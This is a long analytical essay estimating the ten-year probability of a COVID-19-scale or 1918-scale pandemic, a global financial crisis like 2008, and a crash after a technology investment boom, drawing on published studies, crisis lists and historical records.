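Press accounts of this study combined two inconsistent numbers. ScienceAlert's *Stats suggest the probability of a COVID-19-like pandemic is about 2%* put the chance of such a pandemic at around 2% a year, adding up to 38% over a lifetime. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one in a 100-year life is 87%. A 38% chance over the same 100 years would mean about 0.5% a year.

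The 2% is one in 59, rounded up, and refers to a pandemic with as many reported deaths as COVID-19, while the 38% refers to one eight times as deadly. Marani and colleagues included the second case because lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine saved many lives, and one modelling study suggested that some countries would otherwise have had up to eight times as many deaths. Their paper's summary is confusing because it gives the 38% for pandemics "similar to COVID-19" without mentioning the factor of eight.

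Over ten years, the first reading gives a probability of 16% and the second gives 5%. There is an argument for using the 5%, although the 16% seems to be what a forecaster wants because it is for an event like the one that happened. Most of the epidemics the curve is based on ran their course without modern medicine. A virus that would have reached the intensity of COVID-19 in 1800 would probably kill fewer people today, so the next pandemic as intense as COVID-19 would have to come from a more dangerous and therefore rarer virus.

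The factor of eight is too high for the whole world, though, since it is the upper end of estimates for some countries. It also multiplies reported deaths, whereas the 1918 toll is an estimate of all deaths. The World Health Organization's estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths gives an intensity of about 0.95 per thousand per year. On the same curve, that corresponds to a gap of roughly 110 years between such pandemics, or a probability of about 9% over ten years. Multiplying those excess deaths by eight would make COVID-19 without lockdowns deadlier than the 1918 influenza, which is hard to believe. The method therefore supports a ten-year probability of around 10% for another COVID-19, between the two published readings.

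The 95% intervals are too narrow. To produce them, Marani and colleagues randomly changed each historical intensity by up to 50% and refitted the curve, which leaves out other kinds of error. Their results imply about 14 epidemics in 2000–2019, and a count of 14 is compatible with a true rate 40% lower or nearly 50% higher. The curve also treats plague in the seventeenth century and influenza in the twentieth as draws from one distribution. It fits the old data well over almost four orders of magnitude, but nobody can check whether it still describes large epidemics, because its data end in 1945.

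### A simulation of 100,000 years

Madhav and colleagues wrote the other study, and most of them have worked at Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, published the first version in 2023. The study's method resembles the one insurers use for earthquakes and hurricanes, where the historical record also contains too few extreme events.

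The simulation covers influenza and two kinds of coronavirus, with separate runs for haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. The model first uses past frequencies to randomly determine whether a new virus starts spreading in a given year. It then selects a starting place using maps of animal hosts and earlier outbreaks, and draws random values for how contagious and deadly the virus is, how quickly governments react and when a vaccine arrives. Finally, it simulates the spread of the virus between populations, using data on how people travel. The researchers simulated next year 100,000 times. The probability of a pandemic with at least 10 million deaths is the share of those simulated years in which one began.

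In the simulation, respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, 1.6 million from influenza and 0.9 million from coronaviruses, while haemorrhagic fevers killed 26,000. Few individual years were close to these averages. Half of the simulated respiratory outbreaks killed about 120 people each, while the 1.4% that killed over 50 million accounted for 68% of all deaths. An earlier estimate by Fan, Jamison and Summers is similarly skewed, with about 95% of the expected cost of influenza pandemics coming from those that would kill over 7 million people. The expected losses in the newer study are much larger.

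| Deaths from a respiratory pandemic | Annual probability | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 28% | 48% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 19% | 35% |
| At least 25 million | 2.6% | 12% | 23% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 3% | 6% |

Madhav and colleagues put the chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3% a year, or 18% to 26% over ten years. That estimate compares COVID-19's 6.5 million reported deaths with a version of their results that counts only the deaths officials would report. The table's 4.2% annual chance of a pandemic with over 10 million deaths comes from another version, which counts all deaths the virus causes directly. Comparing COVID-19's 11 to 12 million direct deaths with that version gives about 4% a year, or a third over ten years. The two estimates should be nearly the same, so the gap between them indicates how uncertain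 the model is.

The higher estimate fits the historical record poorly. Ten million deaths today is about 0.13% of the world's population. At 4.2% a year, we would expect six pandemics since 1880 to have killed at least that share, but only COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza did. The chance of two or fewer would be about 5%. The model describes today's world, with its air travel and large cities, so it doesn't have to match the whole record. Madhav and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because they leave out laboratory accidents, bioterrorism and unknown kinds of virus, but the record gives little reason to think the true risk is higher than their figures.

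The two studies agree more closely on the most severe pandemics. Marani and colleagues assume that the 1918 influenza killed 1.7% of the population, which would be more than 130 million people today. The simulation gives a pandemic that deadly about a 0.4% chance each year, or 4% over ten years, while the historical curve gives 2.5% over ten years. The simulation study's own comparison with 1918 gave less than 1% over ten years. That figure is probably too low, because it compares an estimate of all deaths in 1918 with only the simulated deaths that officials would report.

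### Official estimates

The British government publishes a probability for a pandemic in its National Risk Register, a list of the most serious risks to the country. The 2023 edition put the chance at between 5% and 25% (The National, *New government register lists most serious threats posed to the UK*, 2023) over the next five years (Walters, *UK warns '25 per cent' chance of 'catastrophic' pandemic*, 2023). Converted to ten years, the range is 10% to 44%, which includes most of the estimates for COVID-19 above and doesn't help much in choosing between them.

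It is also unclear how severe a pandemic the percentage refers to. In the register's worst-case scenario, half of Britain's population falls ill and about 840,000 people die, which is over 1% of the population and about as bad as 1918. If the 5% to 25% applies to this scenario, the government's estimate of the chance of a repeat of 1918 is several times higher than either study's. The percentage makes more sense as the chance of any serious pandemic, with the worst case used for planning.

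In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency published its first five-year assessment of health threats, but reports disagree on the chance it gave for an influenza or coronavirus pandemic. Pulse's *Novel flu and coronavirus infections remain greatest health security threats* reported 5% to 25%, while Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, reported over 25%. A chance above 25% over five years would mean more than 44% over ten, compared with 34% from counting every influenza and coronavirus pandemic since 1880, including the mild one of 2009. The government updated its register in July 2026, and BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) describes the rating for a pandemic as potentially catastrophic with a high likelihood. Official concern may therefore have increased since 2023, but these ratings are too coarse to show by how much.

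### Is the rate rising?

Farming, hunting and deforestation bring people into contact with animal viruses, and all three have expanded. Marani and colleagues cite a study that found a significant increase in new outbreaks between 1940 and 2000. Newer work by some of the researchers who built the simulation found that outbreaks of several dangerous animal viruses are growing exponentially. Travel then spreads the viruses faster. In 2003, one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten people with SARS, a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19. Six of them flew abroad, and within days of Hong Kong's first reported case there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

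Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, an epidemic like that of 1918 would happen every 127 years instead of every 400, raising its ten-year probability from 2.5% to 8%. This assumes that the same share of outbreaks would grow into pandemics. Part of the recorded increase in outbreaks probably comes from better testing, which finds small outbreaks that doctors would once have missed. If so, the number of known outbreaks could triple without any change in the number of pandemics.

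The six pandemics since 1880 show no clear trend in frequency. Two began in the first half of the period and four in the second, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 69% of the time if the rate were constant. A gradual increase in the rate would make little difference within ten years. If the 4.2% annual chance of a pandemic with 10 million deaths rose by 3% every year, the ten-year probability would be 39% instead of 35%.

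Laboratory work is a newer source of risk, and neither study estimates it. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, which is why many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. That pandemic was mild because most people over about 25 were already immune, and many lists of pandemics leave it out. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal market or a laboratory. Advances in biotechnology and AI could make deliberately engineered pandemics more likely, and past frequencies can't be used to estimate that risk.

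However, medicine has improved enormously. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* finds that deaths from epidemics have fallen over time as a share of the world's population. Clean water, antibiotics and the smallpox vaccine probably explain much of that fall, but they would not stop a new respiratory virus. One bad decade could also reverse the trend, since epidemics that killed at least 0.1% of humanity account for 94% of the deaths in that analysis.

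Vaccines are the best reason to expect fewer deaths. Countries began vaccinating people against COVID-19 in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. No vaccine for a new disease had ever arrived that quickly. The simulation already includes vaccines, which become available after 120 to 600 days for viruses like the one behind COVID-19, so only faster ones would be a reason to lower its estimates. Vaccines make a pandemic shorter and less deadly, but they came too late to prevent the closures of spring 2020, and the initial disruption of another pandemic would be much the same.

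Better surveillance could prevent some pandemics. Health authorities contained SARS in 2003 after fewer than 800 deaths, mainly by finding and isolating patients. Isolation worked because people with SARS were most contagious when they were already seriously ill. It failed against COVID-19, which people often passed on before they had any symptoms, and it would probably fail against a new influenza for the same reason.

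In June 2026, the UK Health Security Agency called respiratory viruses the greatest risk to the country's health security and said the threat from emerging infections was persistent and in some cases increasing. The best-known candidate for the next pandemic is H5N1 bird flu, which has spread among American dairy cattle since 2024 and infected dozens of farm workers. By the end of 2025 it had not begun to spread steadily between people. A pandemic could just as easily come from a virus that few people have heard of, as COVID-19 did in 2019.

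### Ten-year probabilities at two severities

| Estimate | At least as deadly as COVID-19 | At least as deadly as the 1918 influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Count since 1880 | 13% | 7% |
| Marani and colleagues | 5% to 16% | 2.5% |
| Madhav and colleagues | 18% to 33% | about 4% |
| UK register of 2023 | 10% to 44% | – |

About 17% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 over ten years, with a range of 8% to 30%. The low end is close to the estimate from the historical curve using excess deaths, and the high end is close to the estimate from the simulation using all direct deaths. The best estimate is a little above the simple count because more travel and more contact with animals have probably raised the rate somewhat, and laboratory accidents add to it.

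A reasonable estimate for a pandemic at least as deadly as the 1918 influenza, relative to population, is about 3% per decade, with a range of 1% to 8%. The count gives 7%, but it rests on one event, and both studies that use more data give lower figures. Most victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors can now treat with antibiotics, so the same virus would probably kill a much smaller share of people today. The 17% includes this 3%, because any pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918 would also be deadlier than COVID-19.

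## How often do financial crises strike, and how often do they become global?

Banking crises happen far more often than severe pandemics or great-power wars. Reinhart and Rogoff (2008), in *Banking Crises*, count 15 in France since 1800, 13 in the United States and 12 in Britain. Most did little harm outside the country where they began. Banks in several of the largest economies have been in crisis at the same time only about five times since 1880.

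When economists date financial crises, they usually mean systemic banking crises, because banks have supplied most of the credit in most countries for two centuries. They list stock market crashes, currency collapses and government defaults separately. The counts below exclude stock market crashes that happened without a banking crisis, such as the dot-com crash of 2000.

### Five lists of crises

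Five teams compiled the lists of financial crises that most researchers use. Michael Bordo, Barry Eichengreen and two colleagues published theirs in 2001, and Reinhart and Rogoff published a longer one in 2009. Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor dated crises in 17 advanced economies. Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia, at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cover most of the world but only since 1970. Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong used bank share prices to correct the older lists. *Financial crises* (Sufi and Taylor, 2021) compares all five, but Taylor helped compile one of them, so he is not a neutral judge.

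| List | What counts as a crisis | Countries | Years | Crises (annual rate per country) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordo, Eichengreen and colleagues | Bank runs with widespread failures, or losses of most of the banking system's capital that the state makes good | 21 before 1945, 56 after | 1880–1997 | 69 in the 17 economies (3.4%) |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | Runs that close one or more banks, or the failure or rescue of an important bank that starts a string of others | 70 | 1800–2010 | 102 in the 17 economies since 1870 (4.3%) |
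| Jordà, Schularick and Taylor | Systemic banking crises, leaving out those during wars | 17 | 1870–2016 | 90 (3.6%) |
| Laeven and Valencia | Serious distress across the banking system, together with major government intervention | over 160 | 1970–2017 | 151 (1.9%) |
| Baron, Verner and Xiong | Large falls in bank share prices, bank failures and panics | 46 | 1870–2016 | 108 in advanced economies |

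Seventeen countries over the 147 years from 1870 to 2016 make 2,499 country-years, so 90 crises give a rate of 3.6% per country per year. The same calculation gives 3.4% for Bordo, Eichengreen and colleagues' list and 4.3% for Reinhart and Rogoff's. Laeven and Valencia's rate is much lower, either because their definition is stricter or because they include many poor countries whose banking systems are too small to cause a national crisis.

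Reinhart and Rogoff have the highest count for the 17 economies because the closure of a single bank can be enough to meet their definition. They record systemic crises in Germany in 1977 and in Britain in 1984 and 1995, when Johnson Matthey Bankers and Barings failed. The other two long lists include none of these. In 2014 Reinhart and Rogoff published a stricter list without the smaller cases. Of the three long lists, only Jordà, Schularick and Taylor's records a crisis in Switzerland in 1991, and it adds Italy and Sweden in 2008. The differences are larger before 1914, when Jordà and his co-authors have many crises in Europe and Japan that the others omit, and Reinhart and Rogoff have more in the United States and Canada.

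How much the lists agree depends on how one measures agreement. Sufi and Taylor report that a crisis on one long list typically has a 70% to 80% chance of appearing on another within two years. Bordo and Meissner (2016), in *Fiscal and Financial Crises*, report average agreement of only 42%. For example, between 1880 and 1913, Reinhart and Rogoff's list and that of Jordà and his co-authors share 16 crises dated to the same year, and another 29 appear on only one list. Bordo and Meissner divide 16 by the total of 45 and get 36%. But each list has only about 30 crises, so half or slightly more of the crises on either one also appear on the other in the same year. Allowing for small differences in dates raises the agreement further.

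Baron, Verner and Xiong tried to remove a bias that affects all the older lists. Historians know what happened after each bank failure, and they may be more inclined to call it a crisis if a deep recession followed. The team therefore used bank share prices, which reflect what investors thought at the time. From about 140 possible crises, they kept 108 and rejected the rest as "spurious", mostly because bank shares had not fallen much. They also added "forgotten" crises that other researchers had missed. A fall in share prices isn't enough to identify a crisis, though. Bank shares fell by more than 30% 269 times, and the team classified only 138 of these crashes as crises. They also found that bank runs do little economic damage unless banks fail.

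Christina and David Romer used OECD reports published between 1967 and 2012 to rate financial distress in 24 advanced countries from 0 to 15, instead of classifying each country as in crisis or not. They found some distress in 11% of their observations, but only about 3% had a rating of 7 or more, which is roughly what others call a crisis. Counting any distress as a crisis would therefore make the rate almost four times as high.

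### Why national rates mislead

At a rate of 3.6% a year, a country has a 96.4% chance of avoiding a new crisis in a given year. If crises in different countries were independent, all 17 advanced economies would avoid one in 54% of years (0.964 to the power 17). At least one would have a new crisis in the other 46%, and at least one crisis over ten years would be almost certain (99.8%). With the lowest and highest rates for the 17 economies, 3.4% and 4.3%, the yearly chance of at least one crisis would be 44% and 53%.

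This calculation is a poor guide to interruptions of AI, because a crisis in Norway or Portugal would not stop a data centre in Texas. Any one of the 17 countries has a 30% chance of a crisis in ten years, but that rate is no better a guide, because it doesn't show how many others would have one at the same time.

The independence assumption is also false. If it held, even at Reinhart and Rogoff's rate of 4.3%, five or more of the 17 economies would enter a crisis in the same year only about once every 1,700 years. By their dates, eight did in 1914 alone: Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States. Six had crises in 1907–08 and nine in 1929–31.

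Reinhart and Rogoff give two reasons for this clustering, and both applied in 2008. Countries are linked, so German and Japanese banks lost money on American mortgages. Countries can also have the same problem at the same time, as Britain, Spain and Ireland did when their own housing bubbles burst. Because crises cluster, even a well-measured national rate can't be converted into a global one, which can only be found by counting global crises. For example, if all 17 economies always had their crises together, there would be a new crisis in only 3.6% of years, but every one would be global.

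### Counting global crises

Bordo and Landon-Lane (2010), in *The Global Financial Crisis of 2007-08*, looked for years in which banking crises struck many countries on several continents, giving more weight to larger economies. They found five global banking crises since 1880:

- 1890–91, when the London bank Barings nearly failed after lending too much to Argentina, and banking panics followed in Europe and Latin America
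- 1907–08, when a panic in New York was followed by crises in France, Italy, Japan, Sweden and elsewhere
- 1913–14, at the outbreak of the First World War
- 1931–32, in the Great Depression
- 2007–08

Two years later, according to Bordo and Meissner, the same authors published a different list of five global crises, which dropped 1907–08, added 1980–81 and moved the Depression crisis to 1929–30. In *Financial Crises, Credit Booms, and External Imbalances* (2011), Jordà, Schularick and Taylor also found five episodes of global financial instability, using data on 14 developed countries that start in 1870. Reinhart and Rogoff list ten periods since 1890 in which crises clustered across countries.

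No global banking crisis has occurred since 2008, so all the rates below cover the years through 2025. The rates based on Jordà and colleagues start in 1870, and the others start in 1880.

| List | Global crises | Count | Annual rate | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordo and Landon-Lane, 2010 | 1890–91, 1907–08, 1913–14, 1931–32, 2007–08 | 5 | 3.4% | 29% |
| Bordo and Landon-Lane, 2012 | 1890–91, 1914, 1929–30, 1980–81, 2007–08 | 5 | 3.4% | 29% |
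| On both of those lists | 1890–91, 1914, the Depression, 2007–08 | 4 | 2.7% | 24% |
| Jordà and colleagues | five episodes since 1870 | 5 | 3.2% | 27% |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | ten periods from 1890–91 to 2007–08 | 10 | 6.8% | 50% |

Reinhart and Rogoff's rate is twice as high because they include waves of crises in poorer countries. Four of their ten periods, in 1981–82, 1987–88, 1994–95 and 1997–98, mainly affected Latin America, Africa or Asia. A fifth, in 1991–92, included Japan, then the world's second-largest economy, but the other rich countries in it were small. The other five struck several of the largest economies, and they are the same five that Bordo and Landon-Lane chose in 2010. Bordo and Landon-Lane's later list includes a crisis in 1980–81, but it did not strike banks in several of the largest economies, because the banking crises of the early 1980s were mostly in developing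 countries.

A major shock must also be at least as disruptive as the crisis of 2008. Bordo and Landon-Lane rank 2008 fourth of their five crises, both by how much of the world it affected and by lost output, and call it comparable to 1907–08. A strict count therefore has four crises, including 2008, which gives a 24% chance over ten years. The war caused the 1914 crisis, so a forecaster who adds the risks of war and financial crisis together would count it twice. Leaving out 1914 but keeping the other four also gives 24%.

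The starting date matters less here than it does for wars. Bordo and Landon-Lane also describe four earlier crises that crossed the Atlantic, beginning in 1825, 1837, 1857 and 1873. Adding these and starting in 1820 gives nine crises in 206 years, or a 35% chance of at least one in ten years. Chance adds more uncertainty than the starting date does. Five crises in 146 years are compatible with annual rates from 1.3% to 6.3%, using the 90% interval from the gamma distribution, so the ten-year probability could be from 13% to 47%.

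### The quiet decades after the Second World War

None of the three long lists includes a crisis in an advanced economy between 1950 and 1972. For the 17 countries, that is 391 country-years without a crisis. If crises were independent and their rate had stayed at 3.6%, the chance of such a run would be less than one in a million.

That figure overstates the evidence, because crises cluster. If they always arrived in groups of four countries, a new group would begin in about 15% of years, and the chance of 23 years without one would be about 3%. Even 3% is probably too low, because the quiet period was picked out in hindsight. But a real change in the rate is still by far a better explanation than chance, partly because there are good reasons to expect one.

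After the Depression, governments limited what banks could do, made them hold more capital and restricted the movement of money across borders. Taylor (2015), in *Credit, Financial Stability, and the Macroeconomy*, thinks it was no coincidence that calm followed, though he allows that other special circumstances of the period may have contributed. Reinhart and Rogoff attribute the calm partly to fast economic growth but more to the controls, though they say they aren't recommending such controls as a way to prevent crises.

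Banking crises returned after fixed exchange rates broke down in the early 1970s and governments began to lift the controls, which fits the same explanation. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart studied 26 banking crises, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, and found that in 18 of them the country had liberalised its financial sector within the previous five years. Canada was one of the few countries that liberalised smoothly.

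In their survey, Sufi and Taylor show how often recessions linked to financial crises began in advanced economies in each period:

| Period | Chance per country per year |
|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 6% |
| 1919–1938 | 5% |
| 1946–1972 | 0% |
| 1973–2008 | 3% |

The constant-rate assumption is weaker for financial crises than for pandemics because the rate of financial crises depends on laws, which governments can change within a few years. Taylor argues that the quiet decades misled economists into thinking that serious banking crises only happened in poorer countries.

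The present resembles the years since 1973 more than the 1950s, because money still moves freely between rich countries. Governments made banks hold considerably more capital after 2008, which should lower the rate of crises somewhat. But much lending has moved from banks to investment funds that face lighter rules, and lenders outside the traditional banking system were at the centre of the 2008 crisis.

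One global crisis occurred in the 53 years from 1973 to 2025, which gives a ten-year probability of 17%. Starting the count in 1946 lowers this to 12%. Adding the virtual event that Sevilla and Erdil recommend raises the two figures to 29% and 21%. The recent record therefore suggests a probability somewhat below the long record's 24% to 29%, but a single event is too little evidence to conclude much more.

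### Which crises reach technology companies

Companies that build AI raise money mainly in American capital markets or from investors around the world. A banking crisis could interrupt this funding by preventing companies from selling shares or bonds in those markets at an acceptable price, or by raising the cost of capital everywhere. Few national crises do either. Japan's banking crisis lasted about a decade from 1992, while American venture capital investment in young companies grew from about $4 billion in 1992 to about $100 billion in 2000. The United States had its own banking crisis in the 1980s, when over a thousand savings and loan associations, which specialised in home mortgages, began to fail. The personal computer industry still grew throughout.

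The global crisis of 2008 began when American house prices fell and securities backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) lost much of their value. Financial firms outside the traditional banking system had financed these securities with short-term loans, and lenders stopped renewing the loans. By September 2007, European banks that held the same securities were in trouble, and customers were queueing to withdraw their money from Northern Rock in Britain. A year later, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and the American government rescued the insurer AIG. Bordo and Landon-Lane attribute the end of the crisis to bank bailouts, government guarantees and very loose monetary policy.

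The 2008 financial crisis hurt technology investment, but only fairly briefly. American venture capital investment fell from about $30 billion in 2008 to about $20 billion in 2009, then returned to around $30 billion by 2011. Six venture-backed companies went public in 2008, compared with 86 the year before. Business investment of all kinds fell by about 15% in 2009, after inflation. Some companies were hardly affected, such as Facebook, which raised $200 million in May 2009.

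Recessions linked to financial crises do longer damage than normal ones. Taylor compares the two in 17 advanced economies since 1870. In a normal recession, investment per person falls by a few per cent and regains its earlier peak within three years. After a financial crisis, it falls by as much as 20% over three years and still hasn't recovered after five. Such a fall would soon matter to the AI industry, which depends heavily on new buildings and equipment, although these figures are for total investment, most of which goes into things other than technology.

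A fall in venture funding is not enough to identify a major shock. Worldwide venture investment fell by about a third in 2022, about as much as American venture investment fell in 2009. Central banks were raising interest rates in 2022 to fight inflation, and the higher cost of capital was enough to cause the fall without a banking crisis anywhere. Counts of banking crises leave out downturns like this one, though it was too mild to count as a major shock by the standard of 2008.

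Silicon Valley Bank is the opposite case, because its failure fell mainly on technology companies. The bank said it did business with nearly half of American venture-backed technology and life-science companies. It had invested much of their deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so thousands of start-ups risked being unable to pay their staff.

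On 12 March 2023 the US government guaranteed every deposit at the failed Silicon Valley Bank, and depositors had their money back the next day. A week later UBS agreed to take over its failing Swiss rival, Credit Suisse. Silicon Valley Bank's failure was nowhere near a global crisis. It would count as a banking crisis under a literal reading of Reinhart and Rogoff's definition, because a run closed at least one bank, but probably not under Laeven and Valencia's, since most of the American banking system remained sound.

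The episode is mildly reassuring, but only because the rescue came within a weekend. Without the guarantee, a failure too small to appear on the stricter lists of crises could have damaged young technology companies more than the 2008 crisis did. Large companies that fund investment from profits would have been much less exposed.

### Can anyone see a crisis coming?

Lending that grows much faster than the economy is a fairly reliable warning sign of a banking crisis, whereas wars and pandemics give little warning ten years ahead. Schularick and Taylor showed the link between lending and crises in 2012 with data on 14 advanced economies going back to 1870, and Jordà and colleagues call credit growth the best predictor of financial instability.

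Sufi and Taylor illustrate the effect with a simple model of the 17 economies, in which p is the chance that a crisis begins in a given country in a given year:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × (change in credit/GDP over the previous five years)

Credit (private borrowing) rose by an average of 5 percentage points of GDP over five years, and a country with average credit growth had a 2.5% chance of a crisis each year. The chance was 5% where credit had risen by about 17 points, one standard deviation above the average, and nearly 10% where it had risen by about 30 points. The 2.5% is lower than the 3.6% from the crisis list partly because the risk climbs faster at higher rates of credit growth, so countries in a credit boom raise the overall average.

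Asset prices also help predict crises. Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They define a "red zone" in which business borrowing and share prices have both risen sharply, or household borrowing and house prices have. They put the chance of a crisis within three years at about 40% in the red zone, compared with about 7% in normal times. Some later work on the 17 economies finds that housing bubbles raise the risk but share price bubbles don't, so a stock market boom without much borrowing may be less dangerous for banks than it looks.

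The red zone changes a ten-year forecast less than a three-year one. Suppose a country has a 40% chance of a crisis in the first three years and then returns to 2.5% a year for the other seven. Its ten-year probability is 50%, compared with 22% if the risk stays at the normal 2.5% throughout. Being in the red zone can therefore roughly double the ten-year estimate for one country, but nobody can say today whether there will be a credit boom in 2032.

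Bordo and Meissner are more sceptical about prediction in general. Before 2008, American credit did not grow far above its trend, because companies borrowed less while households borrowed more. Banks also kept some of their borrowing off their balance sheets, where the standard measures missed it. Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tested the leading explanations of the 2008 crisis across many countries and found that few predicted which countries would suffer most. In an earlier study by Kaminsky and Reinhart, credit growth signalled only half of the crises. Bordo and Meissner also cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down once officials use it as a target. If regulators restrain the kind of lending that caused the last crisis, the next one may have a different cause.

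Financial crises are probably only partly predictable. Credit growth separates riskier periods from safer ones in a long record, and Schularick and Taylor's model, estimated on data up to the 1980s, would have had some success predicting crises in the following decades. But it misses many crises, and even when it puts the risk at 10% a year, there is a 90% chance that the next year will pass without one. The model also predicts only national crises. Whether a crisis becomes global depends on who holds the bad loans, which nobody saw clearly in 2007.

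US household and business debt fell relative to GDP between 2020 and 2024, so credit growth did not point to a crisis. In Sufi and Taylor's model, the chance of a crisis is just under 2% a year for a country where credit has not risen over five years. Share prices were more worrying. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that valuations looked stretched, especially for technology companies focused on AI. High share prices without a credit boom are outside the red zone, but technology companies began to borrow heavily for data centres in 2025. If that borrowing keeps growing quickly, the US business sector could enter the red zone within a few years.

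### The chance over ten years

A reasonable estimate of the chance of a global financial crisis at least as severe as that of 2008 in the next ten years is about 20%, with a range of 10% to 35%. This is slightly below the 24% implied by the record of such crises since 1880, because central banks now lend to banks in a panic much more readily than they did in 1907 or 1931, and because the years since 1946 imply only 12%. It is slightly above the 17% implied by the years since 1973, because that figure is based on a single crisis in 53 years and could easily be too low. The high end of the range allows for a growing credit boom in the United States, and the low end for the possibility that the rules introduced after 2008 work about as well as those of the 1950s.

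## How often do investment booms in new technologies end in a crash?

The 20% chance of a global financial crisis over ten years is an average across calm and overheated periods. AI is already in a technology investment boom, a rapid rise in investment and asset prices around a new technology. We therefore need to know how likely a crash is within five or ten years once a boom is under way, and how soon it would come. That likelihood can differ from the average, just as people with high blood pressure have strokes at a different rate from people in general.

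An investment boom can end in a crash in share prices or in spending. Here, a price crash means that shares in the companies at the centre of the boom fall by at least 40% within two years, and a spending crash means that yearly investment in the technology falls by at least 25%. Only a spending crash directly reduces the computing power that AI developers can buy.

### Four famous crashes

Most of these figures are approximate, especially for the United States in the 1870s, when nobody compiled national accounts.

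| Boom | Peak investment, share of GDP | Take-off to price peak | Fall in share prices | Fall in investment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 7% | 1843–45, 2 years | about 65% by 1850 | about 75% by the early 1850s | investment in the 1860s |
| American railways | 5% to 6% | 1865–73, 8 years | 47% by 1877 | about 75% by 1875 | shares in 1880, construction about 1881 |
| Electricity and radio, US | about 1%, electric utilities only | 1921–29, 8 years | about 90% for utilities by 1932 | about 85% for utilities by 1933 | shares in the 1960s, investment after 1945 |
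| Internet and telecoms, US | about 1.2%, telecoms only | 1995–2000, 5 years | 78% for the Nasdaq index by 2002 | about 50% for telecoms by 2003 | Nasdaq in 2015 |

In Britain, railway shares roughly doubled within a few years. Parliament authorised about 3,000 miles of track in 1845, as much as in the previous 15 years, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. Share prices peaked that year, shortly before the Bank of England raised interest rates. Investment kept rising for two more years and reached £44 million in 1847, according to The Property Chronicle. That was half of all investment in the country. Companies had sold shares for a small deposit and could demand the rest in instalments as they built. These demands drained money from savers and contributed to a banking panic in October 1847.

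Economists still disagree about whether the British Railway Mania of the 1840s was a bubble. Gareth Campbell compared how investors priced railway shares and other shares, and concluded that a bubble did not cause the rise and fall in prices. Another explanation that assumes rational investors is that a technology becomes riskier to own once the whole economy depends on it, so investors pay less for its shares. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, built a daily share index for 1843–50 and found little evidence for that explanation. For a forecaster, the size of the fall matters more than whether it followed a bubble.

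American railways doubled their network between 1865 and 1873, to about 70,000 miles, mostly with borrowed money. On 18 September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and dozens of railways went bankrupt over the next few years. Track construction fell from over 7,000 miles in the peak year (1871 or 1872, depending on the source) to fewer than 2,000 in 1875.

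Radio and electric power were the glamorous industries of the 1920s. Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* reports that a share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. The stock did not regain its 1929 price until the 1960s, when the company made most of its money from television. Electric utilities fell almost as far, partly because holding companies such as Samuel Insull's had borrowed at several levels of ownership, so a small drop in income at the bottom wiped out the shareholders at the top. The Great Depression caused much of this damage, which makes 1929 the weakest example of a technology boom causing its own crash.

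The internet boom is the most recent example. In February 2000 the online toy shop eToys was valued at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, and it went bankrupt about a year later. Telecoms companies did more of the physical investment. They borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, but traffic grew more slowly than they had assumed. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was then the largest in American history. Total business spending on information technology fell by only about 15% and returned to its 2000 level around 2005.

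### Booms that did not become famous

All four of these booms crashed, but booms that crash are more likely to be remembered, so these cases overstate the risk. Two booms that few people remember went better for investors. In the 1830s, British investors committed over 8% of GDP to an earlier set of railways. Prices collapsed, then recovered, and investors ended up with better returns than the rest of the market. American health-sector shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for three more years.

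*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) provides the best estimate that avoids this selection. It identifies every American industry between 1926 and 2014 whose stocks at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. Because this rule depends only on the rise, it includes booms that continued as well as booms that collapsed.

Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017) reports that 21 of 40 booms lost more than 40% within the next two years. That is 53%, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen two-year period since 1928. The risk rises with the size of the boom, from about 20% for industries that beat the market by 50 percentage points to about 80% for those that beat it by 150.

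Fama was still right that average returns after a boom were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. An investor who sold every booming industry would have gained little, but had good reason to worry about a crash.

The 53% crash rate comes from only forty cases, so chance alone makes it compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 40% to 65%. The real uncertainty is larger because some of the booms were part of the same event. For example, stock prices in several technology industries doubled together in the late 1990s and then crashed together. Greenwood and colleagues also used data on sectors in other countries from 1985 to 2014, but those data include some of the same booms.

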